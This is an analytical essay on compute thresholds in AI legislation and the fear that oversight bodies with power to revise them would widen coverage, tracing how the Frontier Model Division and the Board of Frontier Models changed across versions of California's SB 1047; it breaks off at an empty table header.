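# Who may redraw the line: delegated compute thresholds, frontier AI oversight bodies and the fear of mission creep

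## Compute thresholds, delegated power and the argument that coverage will keep widening

Several laws on artificial intelligence reserve their heaviest duties for the largest models, which they identify by a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one ten times higher, at 10^26. A law's coverage is the set of models or developers to which its duties apply.

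These thresholds are not expected to last, so some laws and bills also delegate power to an executive body to move the threshold or name individual models without a new law. Critics fear mission creep, in which a body extends its reach beyond the purpose for which it was given power. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, raised this fear about the Frontier Model Division, a state office that earlier versions of the bill would have created.

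### What the threshold counts

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, against a very large body of data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of operations involved. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second and completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

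Developers get there with thousands of chips. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out the general formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × running time × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, typically 20% to 60%, because they spend some time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed near 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilization, that cluster performs about 6.6 × 10^18 operations a second, passing 10^25 operations after roughly 18 days and 10^26 after just under six months. One can also estimate the total without hardware data by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in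 the training run, then by six, since each parameter requires about two operations when the model processes a token and four more when training corrects the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, this shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

The total also depends on which operations count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run over the bulk of the data, because later fine-tuning usually adds around 1% and many downstream developers repeat it. Recital 111 of the AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a developer that generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation behind all 100, but need not count the training of a parent model used in distillation, the technique of training one model on another's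 outputs. Estimates may be off by 30%. According to the guidelines, the list of exclusions "may change as technology evolves". This matters for the argument about delegated power because officials can change which models are covered by changing which operations count, even if they leave the threshold alone.

The main reason to use a compute threshold is that the figure is available early. A developer has to budget for its chips, so it can estimate training compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check the usage without seeing how the model works. Training compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute in a training run and the model's prediction error, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. A compute threshold also spares small firms, at least at first, because runs that large are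 expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate computing costs of about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26, using an optimistic rental price and leaving out salaries.

The same two researchers call compute a very crude proxy for risk because compute correlates only loosely with error, error with capability, and capability with harm. They would therefore use the threshold only as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify a regulator and test their models, and would base the required safeguards on the test results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly describes the choice of a threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured.

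### Why a fixed number ages, and who can change it

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute each year, so a threshold meant to catch that level would have to fall. Meanwhile, training compute for notable models has grown four- to five-fold a year, and the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years, so a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models would have to rise. Efficiency gains can support a change in either direction, because Heim and Koessler note that they also bring startups and academics within reach of dangerous capabilities, and lowering the threshold to keep pace would put heavy duties on many small developers.

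Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose, which the texts do not always make clear. Recital 111 describes the EU figure as an "initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time", without specifying up or down. It also defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as a group that changes over time. On that reading, the threshold should rise with the frontier. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the American 10^26 figure as intended to rise so that it affects only a small number of systems.

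Changing the number cannot fix every way in which a training-compute threshold becomes outdated. Models now gain capability from computation at the time of use, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no existing regime that attaches a duty to this computation. In its illustration, a capability that requires 10^26 training operations for a model answering in one pass requires only 10^24 for a model that can sample repeatedly and reason for longer. An official who can only change the threshold might be tempted to lower it to compensate. Erben and colleagues consider a similar case, improvements that need little compute and are made after the main training run, and warn that lowering the threshold dramatically would bring in a very large number of models and still not reliably identify the frontier.

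Legislators have three broad ways to change a compute threshold. They can amend the number themselves, which keeps the decision with elected members but ties a technical figure to the legislative calendar. They can let officials amend it. Or they can ask officials to review the number and recommend a change, then vote on the recommendation themselves.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for letting officials set compute thresholds, because innovation soon outdates any fixed threshold and regulators need to revise it quickly. Its example is the EU's delegated act, a measure by which the Commission can amend non-essential parts of a law unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Executive Order 14110 similarly required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for coverage and update them "as needed on a regular basis".

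A formula could in principle replace the official. For example, the law might set the threshold at one-tenth of the largest known training run, so that it adjusts automatically. Erben and colleagues object that developers could not plan around such a figure and that leading laboratories could influence it by choosing what to disclose. Heim and Koessler, who are friendlier to the idea, would still let regulators override the formula as knowledge of the risks improves, which would bring back the official's discretion.

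### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the mission-creep argument runs as follows.

1. The body may change coverage on its own authority.
2. Its incentives favour more coverage over less.
3. Outside checks are too weak to hold it back.
4. Therefore coverage will outgrow the purpose for which the legislature granted the power.

Anyone can test the claim about authority by reading the statute, and statutes differ widely in what they let officials change and on what grounds. The claim about checks is also partly legal, though a right of objection on paper may have little effect if nobody has the staff or information to use it. The argument depends mostly on the claim about incentives, which concerns human behaviour. If officials have no particular wish to expand coverage, the threshold could stay where it is even under broad authority and weak supervision.

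The premises, if true, also show only that coverage will grow, not that it will grow beyond the law's purpose. A law meant to cover a fixed level of dangerous capability may need a lower threshold just to keep covering it. To reach the conclusion, a critic has to add the premise that officials will want more coverage than the purpose requires.

### What officials want

The best-known support for that addition comes from the economist William Niskanen (1968), who proposed in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* that bureaucrats maximize their bureau's total budget. He argued that salary, power, patronage and public reputation all rise with the budget, and that even an official who mainly wants to make changes in the public interest needs money to do so.

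In Niskanen's model, the bureau makes the legislature a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a set output for a set budget. Miller and Moe, restating the theory, add that the offer is hard to refuse because the bureau has an effective monopoly over information about its true costs. In Niskanen's example, the first unit of a service is worth about 200 to the public and each further unit is worth one less, while the average cost per unit starts at 75 and rises by 0.25 with every unit added. A competitive industry would supply 100 units. The bureau supplies about 167, the point at which the total value of the service only just covers its total cost. The last unit costs about 158 and is worth about 33. The bureau produces far too much, though it wastes nothing in the usual sense, and the surplus that consumers would have enjoyed disappears.

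In AI oversight, the equivalent of a bureau's output is the number of models under supervision, and lowering the threshold is a very easy way to increase it. But the analogy is weak on funding. Niskanen's bureau receives its budget and its output in one bargain, while an official who lowers a threshold gets the additional models at once and more money only if the legislature later votes for it. Until then, the same staff has more files to read. Erben and colleagues treat the regulator's limited capacity as a reason to raise the EU threshold, the reverse of what a simple budget-maximizing theory predicts. The theory should fit better where covered developers pay fees to the body that oversees them.

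Niskanen reformulated his model in 1975, drawing on a critique by Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger, as the Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) recounts. The revised version gives a central place to the discretionary budget, the money left over once a bureau has paid the minimum cost of its work. An official who cares about that remainder has good reason to avoid unfunded duties. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981), which presented itself as the first direct empirical test of the original theory, derived two sets of predictions about the demand for public services and for public-sector labour, and found support for neither in the existing research. This weakens the presumption that agencies want to grow, but the study concerned government services in general and doesn't show what a small technical regulator would do.

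Other scholars argue that legislatures keep more control over agencies than they appear to. *Niskanen bureaucrats and politicians*, on adambrown.info, lists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) and Kiewiet and McCubbins (1991) among the works that answered Niskanen in this way. McCubbins and Schwartz compared the usual method of control to a fire alarm. Legislators give affected groups the means to complain and act when someone does, rather than patrolling the agency themselves. Consultation duties and objection periods work this way. Frontier AI developers seem likely to use them because they are few, rich and well advised. The smaller firms that a lower threshold would newly cover may be less able to.

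Scholars in a second tradition, which goes back to the economist George Stigler, expect the regulated industry to capture its regulator. Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* discusses this view alongside Niskanen's theory and Leaver's model of officials who worry about their reputations, and argues that all these motives can operate together. Capture usually suggests narrower coverage, though a large incumbent may favor a low threshold that raises costs for its smaller rivals. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold, which would narrow coverage, to ease the burden on local firms.

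Coverage can also widen through inertia, because changing a threshold takes evidence, drafting and consultation and invites challenge, while leaving it alone takes no effort. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. In such a case, an expansionist body and a slow one can look the same to outsiders, since coverage grows under both.

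### Three kinds of widening, and a test

People who fear mission creep expect active widening, in which officials lower a threshold, name a model or reinterpret a definition so that it covers more. Officials can also use these tools to narrow coverage. When the Commission drafted its guidelines on which models count as general-purpose at all, it first proposed an indicative figure of 10^22 FLOP, then raised it to 10^23 after public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

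Passive widening happens when more models cross a threshold that nobody has changed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that any static compute threshold will capture more models each year, at an accelerating rate. Officials who could raise the threshold but don't are partly responsible for the result. Still, their fault is neglect, and coverage would widen in the same way under a law that delegated no power.

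Sometimes the legislature itself later passes a broader law. Officials' advice may have prompted the law, but elected members chose to pass it, so it is poor evidence about the danger of delegation.

Two questions then apply to any law that delegates this power. Did officials use it to widen coverage, narrow coverage, or not at all? And did coverage move away from the law's stated purpose? Mission creep, as the critics mean it, requires both that officials widen coverage and that coverage departs from the law's purpose. Lowering a threshold to keep covering the capabilities the law was written to catch widens coverage but stays within that purpose. A law meant for frontier models can also drift from its purpose without officials widening coverage, if they leave the threshold alone while more and more ordinary models exceed it. Narrowing is evidence against the claim about incentives. Non-use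 is harder to interpret because it can result from restraint, inertia or fear of a legislative rebuke, and a year or two of it from a new office is weak evidence of what the office will do later.

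## SB 1047's Frontier Model Division and the objections to it

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to guard against what the bill called critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. Before training a covered model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. The Frontier Model Division would collect developers' paperwork, publish guidance and advise the state's Attorney General, who would bring any lawsuit.

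For its first four months, the bill gave the Division no power to change the definition of a covered model. During that time, coverage was most likely to grow through a clause that extended the definition to models of similar capability. The clause applied without any decision by an official. An Assembly committee gave the Division power over the definition in June, and the Legislature removed the Division from the bill in August, so the strict form of the mission-creep argument applied for only about two months.

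### What the Division could do

The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) placed the Division in the Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's own computer projects. The Division had twelve duties, including reviewing developers' yearly certifications, publishing anonymized incident reports, accrediting private auditors for three-year terms and drafting model jury instructions for lawsuits. It would also appoint a committee to advise the governor on when AI might call for a state of emergency.

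The Division's influence would have come mainly from guidance. The bill required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included guidance from the Division and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, as well as industry best practices and the standards of private bodies. A developer's safety protocol also had to meet any "other criteria stated by the Frontier Model Division in guidance". The Division could therefore have made the law much more demanding for the developers it already covered, but could not have extended it to others.

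The Division's position then shifted as the bill moved through the two chambers.

| Text (2024) | Division's home | Say over coverage | Force of its guidance | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Department of Technology | None | Developers must implement it | Division accredits them; use is voluntary |
| June 5 | Department of Technology | Guidance, by July 2026, on how to tell whether a model is covered | Developers must implement it | Division accredits them; use is voluntary |
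| Committee amendments, June 18 | Government Operations Agency, under a new Board of Frontier Models | Yearly regulations that set the compute thresholds, the first due by January 1, 2027 | Developers must consider it | Certificate from an accredited auditor compulsory from 2028 |
| July 3 | As on June 18 | As on June 18 | As on June 18 | Yearly independent audit from 2028; no accreditation |

Amendments both expanded and narrowed the Division's role. By June legislators had dropped its duties to host confidential forums for developers, monitor the market for AI models and advise the Legislature on request. The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) limited the covered guidance to material relevant to managing the safety risks of potentially hazardous models, and removed private standards bodies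 from the list of those who write it. The same set of amendments that gave the Division control of the thresholds also changed developers' duty from following its guidance to considering it.

Legislators and advocates pressed for a stronger Division. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill, suggested that Wiener "bolster the role" of the Division and build up its resources. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wanted either audits by the Division or compulsory audits by auditors the Division had certified. This was arguably expansion before the office existed, but because the requests came from outside the Division, they are weak evidence of what its own officials would have wanted.

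The officials' incentives would have depended partly on money. From the first version of the bill, the Division could charge fees, including one for each certification, up to the reasonable cost of its work. More covered developers would have meant more fees, which is the situation that best fits Niskanen's theory. The cap left no surplus, but an official who wanted a larger total budget could still have justified one by pointing to a larger caseload. However, the fees went into a state fund that the Division could spend "only upon appropriation by the Legislature", a condition that stayed in every version through July. Legislators could have refused to pay for growth they disliked, but doing so would not have reversed a lower threshold.

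### The capability limb

The February definition covered any model trained on more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the benchmarks commonly used to test the best models, and any model that fell short on one benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability". These two capability criteria determined how coverage would change over time.

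By March the capability test was worded more carefully. It covered a model if its training compute was large enough that it could reasonably be expected to match the performance of a model trained on more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The year had also appeared in the plain compute test, where the Senate Judiciary Committee attributed it to a drafting error and Wiener agreed to delete it. It stayed in the capability test, where it set the standard at the performance that 10^26 operations could achieve in that year.

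Reaching a fixed level of performance gets cheaper over time. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year. Matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would then take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and 1.2 × 10^24 in 2028. At the rental price Heim and Koessler use, the 2028 run would cost under $1 million. The bill would have reached firms with roughly a hundredth of the compute it seemed to require, without any change to the number in its text or any action by an official. At this stage the definition had no minimum cost to exclude them.

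The compute threshold was much less alarming than the capability limb. Wiener told the Senate committee that developers had probably used only about 10^25 operations for the largest models so far, and President Biden's executive order already used 10^26 to trigger federal reporting. A developer could also check its compute against a number in advance. Under the capability limb, it had to predict, before training, how a model would score on tests that the bill didn't name, against a class of models that did not yet exist. The February text had at least left the comparison to "industry best practices and relevant standard setting organizations", but the March wording didn't say who would make it. The developer would have had to guess first, and the Attorney General and a court might have disagreed later.

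A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained of "little to no certainty as to what this translates to in practice". The Senate Judiciary Committee largely agreed, faulting the definition in its analysis for "a lack of clarity" and asking who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to work on the problem.

He answered the broader worry, that the bill would burden ordinary companies, by saying it reached only "a very small handful" of developers whose models were "today costing in excess of $100 million". Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group and one of the bill's three sponsors, likewise said the law would not burden smaller startups. This was a fair description of 2024 but not of what the bill would do by 2028, because the $100 million figure was then an observation about current prices and not part of the bill's definition of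 the models it covered. Critics who expected coverage to spread read the spring text more accurately.

Whether that spread would have been mission creep depends on whether the models were dangerous. According to the Senate committee, this part of the definition was meant to keep the bill covering models powerful enough to cause critical harms as the right thresholds changed. Covering a cheap 2028 copy of a dangerous 2024 model would have served that goal, but nobody knew whether models at that level would be dangerous. Wiener justified 10^26 by arguing that existing models showed warning signs and that larger ones therefore needed testing. If testing had found them harmless, the definition would still have covered more and more harmless models as training got cheaper. Stopping this would have required a new statute, whereas an official with power over the definition could have stopped it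 without one.

By June 5 Wiener had removed that part of the test. The bill now covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at market prices, which put the reassurance he had offered in April into the bill itself.

### How the Division gained the power to redefine a covered model

The version with the fixed number and the dollar floor was soon amended. On June 18 the Assembly's privacy committee took up the bill, and its staff proposed that the Division set the compute thresholds. The committee approved the amended bill unanimously. The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to Tech Policy Press, when the Division had no such power.

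*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, argues that the bill's 10^26 threshold might prove too high or too low. Better data and designs might one day make a 10^25 model capable of critical harm, in which case the threshold should fall. The analysis notes that the EU had already chosen 10^25. Alternatively, 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless, and testing them rigorously would make little sense once models a thousand times larger existed. The threshold should then rise, "if for no other reason than to avoid overwhelming the Frontier Model Division".

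The California Legislature's text of July 3 required the Division to issue regulations updating the definition by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The new thresholds had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, and they had to apply to the models that "pose the greatest risk of causing or enabling critical harms". In setting them, the Division had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as likely to cause such harm, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of industry, academics, government and open-source developers. If it adopted no regulation by the deadline, the original figures stayed in force until it did.

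A critic can say that the duty to act every year gave officials a regular occasion to expand the bill's reach, but it also required them to ask whether the threshold had become too low. The law firm Orrick (2024) mentioned only the possibility of expansion when it advised clients on July 19 that updated definitions "may expand the applicability of the bill", though it thought most businesses had little to fear from the bill.

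The committee's staff expected the objection and replied that the Division's discretion was "considerably constrained", but some of the constraints they listed were loose. "Widely accepted" international standards could have supported lowering the threshold to the EU's figure as easily as leaving it unchanged. The "greatest risk" test is comparative, which favours a threshold that rises with the frontier, but the Division would have decided which models met it.

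The $100 million cost floor was firmer than the compute threshold, because only the Legislature could change it, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation. Foley & Lardner, another law firm, told clients that the $100 million was the figure to watch. The blogger Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* describes the same structure in the August text: the compute test could exclude some models that cost enough, "but not the reverse". Since a newly trained model had to pass both tests, the Division couldn't have reached a new model that cost $50 million to train, however far it lowered the compute threshold. For new models, the July text didn't support the prediction that officials would keep lowering the threshold until it covered startups.

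### The gap for fine-tuned models

The July text was much less protective of people who fine-tune (further train) an existing model. It counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and it made whoever did the fine-tuning the responsible developer. From 2027 the Division would set that threshold as well. The original model had to have cost more than $100 million, but there was no minimum cost for the fine-tuning.

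This undercuts the claim in the committee's analysis that the bill's requirements "only impact models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train". At Heim and Koessler's price, fine-tuning at the initial threshold would cost about $21 million, and the Division could have lowered that threshold.

The same analysis gives a reason why it might have. It describes the fine-tuning threshold as the more serious problem, because a model's behaviour can change after very little extra training. Leaked figures, which the committee's staff treat with caution, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance suggested that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing how its models behaved. That is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training tokens. For a model trained on 10^26 operations, the same ratio gives around 1.5 × 10^18 operations,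 which a single A100 chip could finish in under an hour and a half at top speed.

Nobody proposed a threshold close to that. The Division would have had to show that its threshold picked out the models with the greatest risk of critical harm, and a change in behaviour isn't a dangerous capability. But a short round of fine-tuning that strips a model's safeguards might well produce such a model. An official acting in good faith, on evidence already on the committee's record, could have brought many small developers under the bill. This possibility is the best support for the mission creep argument against any version of the bill that included the Division. It doesn't require officials to seek more power for themselves, and if short fine-tuning runs really were dangerous, covering those developers would have stayed within the bill's purpose.

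The trade associations had made a similar objection in April, when they complained that the definition of covered models "scopes in any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users". That was an overstatement at the time, because the bill treated modified copies as derivative models and exempted them from most of its requirements, leaving the main duties with the original developer. The complaint had more basis in July, because the bill by then would have let a regulation move the line between a derivative and a new covered model.

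A lower threshold would also have shifted some responsibility from the original developer to the fine-tuner sooner. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee its model's safety after someone else had added compute equal to nearly a third of that used in the original training. Large laboratories might have welcomed that shift, and small firms would have had reason to resist it.

### Who would have checked the Division

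The committee's staff saw that the Division would now "determine which entities are subject to the provisions" and influence how strictly the state enforced them. Because they wanted transparency, accountability and public participation in the process, they moved the Division from the Department of Technology to the Board of Frontier Models, whose five members would include one each from industry, academia and the open-source community. So at least some of the people who wrote the power into the bill shared the critics' unease about it.

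The July text also let employees of the Division report the Division's violations of the law to the State Auditor. Because this check covered only illegal acts, it would not have stopped the Division from lawfully lowering a threshold when outsiders thought that unwise. The main restraints on such a decision were the Board, the wording of the statute and the Legislature's control of the Division's funding.

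### Objections that had little to do with coverage

Most of the opposition that the two committees recorded concerned other issues. The opponents quoted in the June analysis did not argue that the Division would keep widening its reach, and could hardly have done so, because the text they were addressing gave it no power over the thresholds. In April the trade associations had made nearly the opposite complaint about the definition, writing that such thresholds "will become obsolete within a year, requiring the law to change yet again". The obvious remedy is to let officials revise the number, but that also makes active widening possible. A critic can consistently reject both a fixed number and a movable one, but only by objecting to compute thresholds as such. The associations also made that objection, arguing that small models can be riskier than large ones.

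Under the early bill's certification process, developers were to consider, before training, whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities and so earn an exemption from most duties. The associations called this a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model to test it. The Senate committee replied that the bill required a developer only to determine whether it could make such a finding, and did not forbid training if it couldn't. The Assembly committee was more sympathetic and removed the catch-22 by abolishing the exemption, which meant that every developer of a covered model would carry the full set of duties.

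Some objections would have applied even if the threshold had been fixed permanently at 10^26. The trade associations argued that developers would be liable for harmful uses they could not foresee, and that the duty to build in a full shutdown would stop them releasing models for others to download and run. The June amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. The worry about liability partly remained, because a developer still could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of enabling critical harm in someone else's hands. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, also argued that the bill favoured the largest existing models and those built on them over new entrants.

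Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was among the few companies likely to train a covered model, did have concerns about the Division. On July 23 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. In a follow-up letter in August, Anthropic recalled that one of its central concerns had been the Division's "prescriptive guidance", backed by enforcement before any harm had occurred. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company thought this approach too inflexible for a technology at such an early stage.

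The July text gives that objection partial support. Developers only had to consider the Division's guidance, along with advice from NIST and other standards bodies. But the Division could issue "more specific components of or requirements under" the statutory duties, and it would have advised the Attorney General on violations. It would also have proposed jury instructions on how to judge whether one developer's safety protocol was inferior to another's, although the state's Judicial Council could have declined to adopt them. For a first violation, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of a model's compute cost, or $10 million on a $100 million run, without proof that anyone had been hurt. A cautious company would probably have treated the Division's guidance as close to binding. Anthropic feared a regulator that asked too much of a few firms, which could have happened even if the list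 of covered firms never grew.

In August the California Legislature removed the Division and gave the yearly update to the Government Operations Agency, subject to the Board's approval.

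## The Board of Frontier Models and how far it could have widened SB 1047

Wiener announced the amendments that removed the Frontier Model Division on August 15, 2024. The power to change the compute thresholds passed to the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government. The Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve every change, would have grown from five members to nine. Neither body could change the minimum costs of $100 million for training a model and $10 million for fine-tuning one, which left officials little room to bring in more developers.

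### What the August amendments changed

Calvin describes the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, an account from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. Some stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead", so the amendments moved the Division's three most important duties to the Agency: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. Developers would send their compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General.

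According to Zvi, critics such as Tyler Cowen and Dean Ball had warned that new regulators look for things to regulate. The amendments partly addressed this concern. The Agency already had other work, so its importance didn't depend on how many AI models it supervised, and it gained no income from supervising more. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that the August text dropped the Division's power to charge fees, which was the feature that had best fitted Niskanen's theory.

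The Board matches the critics' description somewhat better, because frontier models were its only subject and the governor could appoint an executive officer to run it. But it couldn't have lowered a threshold alone. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the Agency had to issue the regulations and the Board had to approve them before they took effect. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) and Zvi, however, describe the Board as the body that updates the thresholds.

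The amendments gave officials more power in one area, audits. The Agency would have written binding rules for auditors, whereas the Division could only have offered them guidance. The amendments also moved the first compulsory audits from 2028 to 2026. The Agency's safety guidance for developers remained advisory and had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the federal AI Safety Institute. So officials could have made the law more demanding for developers it already covered, mainly through the audits.

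The final text also made a lower threshold easier to justify by replacing the comparative "greatest risk" test with "significant risk", which is closer to a fixed standard. If better algorithms had made cheaper models dangerous, the Agency would have had good grounds for lowering the threshold to cover them.

The evidence the Agency had to consider included the compute used to train covered models that someone had identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable critical harm. Newly trained covered models were all above the existing threshold, so this evidence could have shown that the threshold was too low but would rarely have shown that it was too high. An official who wanted to lower it would have needed other support, such as the scientific literature or the EU's figure of 10^25.

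The July text's yearly timetable carried over, as did its default, which kept the original thresholds in force until the Agency adopted a regulation. The thresholds would presumably also have stayed in force if the Board had refused to approve a regulation.

### Who would have sat on the Board

The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI. The Senate Rules Committee would have appointed the last two, and the bill set no professional requirement for them. Whoever appointed a member could also dismiss that member, and nobody could serve more than eight consecutive years.

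The governor would have had the most influence. The bill set no voting rule, but under a simple majority his five appointees could have approved or blocked a new threshold without any of the Legislature's four. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* had complained that the July version created a "politically-controlled agency with unilateral power to set standards". Enlarging the Board did little to reduce political control, since the governor already chose three of the five members in the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in June. Requiring the Board's approval did more to limit the Agency's unilateral power, but the governor's influence over the Board would have weakened that check whenever he and the Agency agreed.

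Neither side of the argument over coverage would have had a reliable majority on the board. The three experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety might have favoured a lower threshold if they saw dangerous models below it. The industry and open-source members would more likely have opposed one. The two academics and the Rules Committee's two appointees could have voted either way.

A conflict-of-interest rule limited who could fill the industry seat. Members could have no financial interest in "an entity that is subject to regulation by the board", either when appointed or later. That seems to exclude employees and shareholders of any company that trains a covered model, so the seat would probably have gone to someone from a smaller firm or someone who had left the industry. A member from a smaller firm would have had an unusual reason to oppose a lower threshold, because they would no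 longer have qualified for the seat if the change brought their firm under the bill.

### What the $100 million had to pay for

The final text covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars". "Which" is ambiguous, but it must refer to the computing power rather than the model, because the bill based the cost on average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes a clearer earlier version, "the cost of that quantity of computing power". Salaries, data and office space therefore didn't count. A company that spent $150 million on a model, $60 million of it on compute at market prices, would have stayed outside the bill however low the Agency set the compute threshold.

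The calculation used rental prices even for developers that owned their chips. If a laboratory could run its own cluster for half the market rate, its model would have met the condition once the laboratory had spent $50 million on compute. The bill required the developer to make a reasonable assessment of the market price and did not let the Agency set it.

The wording changed slightly from 2027, when the bill referred to "a quantity of computing power determined by the Government Operations Agency", the cost of which had to exceed $100 million. Read literally, this applies the cost test to the Agency's threshold and not to the developer's training run, so the Agency could not have chosen a threshold worth less than $100 million. The more natural reading applies the test to the run, as before. Under either reading, the Agency could not have extended the bill to a newly trained model that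 used less than $100 million of compute.

The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, added in August, closed the July text's gap for very short and cheap runs. Calvin calls the minimum "permanent" because no government agency could change it. Only inflation or a new law could have done so, as with the $100 million figure.

Some opponents overlooked these limits or were objecting to earlier versions of the bill. Zvi reports an informal survey in which only about a quarter of respondents were confident that officials couldn't lower the $100 million figure. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", which Brookings lists as a misrepresentation. The claim was wrong about the final bill but had some basis in the July text.

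The bill made original developers responsible for "covered model derivatives", which were meant to include versions that someone else had lightly fine-tuned. But with the new minimum, the final definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning stayed within the compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a version that someone had fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative. Zvi assumed that the original developer remained responsible for cheap fine-tuning, and a court might have agreed, since the bill was to be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

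That instruction also matters for coverage, because the bill didn't specify which operations count as training. Suppose a developer spent $80 million of compute on the main training run and $30 million on generating synthetic data for it. The model falls below the $100 million minimum if only the main run counts, but passes it if both count, and its operation count rises too. A broad interpretation could therefore have brought in models that a lower threshold could not. Developers would have decided first what counted, and the Attorney General and the courts could have disagreed later. The Agency might have tried to settle the question by regulation, but its express power covered only the two thresholds.

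### How much room the minimum costs left

How far the Agency could have widened coverage by lowering a threshold depends on the price of compute. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, close to the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, completes 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour if it runs at 40% of that speed. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, a round number for illustration, $100 million pays for 50 million chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million.

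At that price, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 7.2 × 10^25 would have added models whose compute cost between $100 million and $139 million. Lowering it further, even to zero, would have added none, because every cheaper model failed the cost test.

If the chip rents for less than $1.44 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million. The cost test then already excludes every model near the threshold, so lowering the threshold has no effect. Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of $70 million for such a run implies a rental price of about $1 an hour for this chip. At that price, the Agency could not have widened coverage of newly trained models even in 2024.

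| Rental price per chip-hour | Operations for $100 million | How far the 10^26 threshold could usefully fall | Operations for $10 million | How far the 3 × 10^25 threshold could usefully fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
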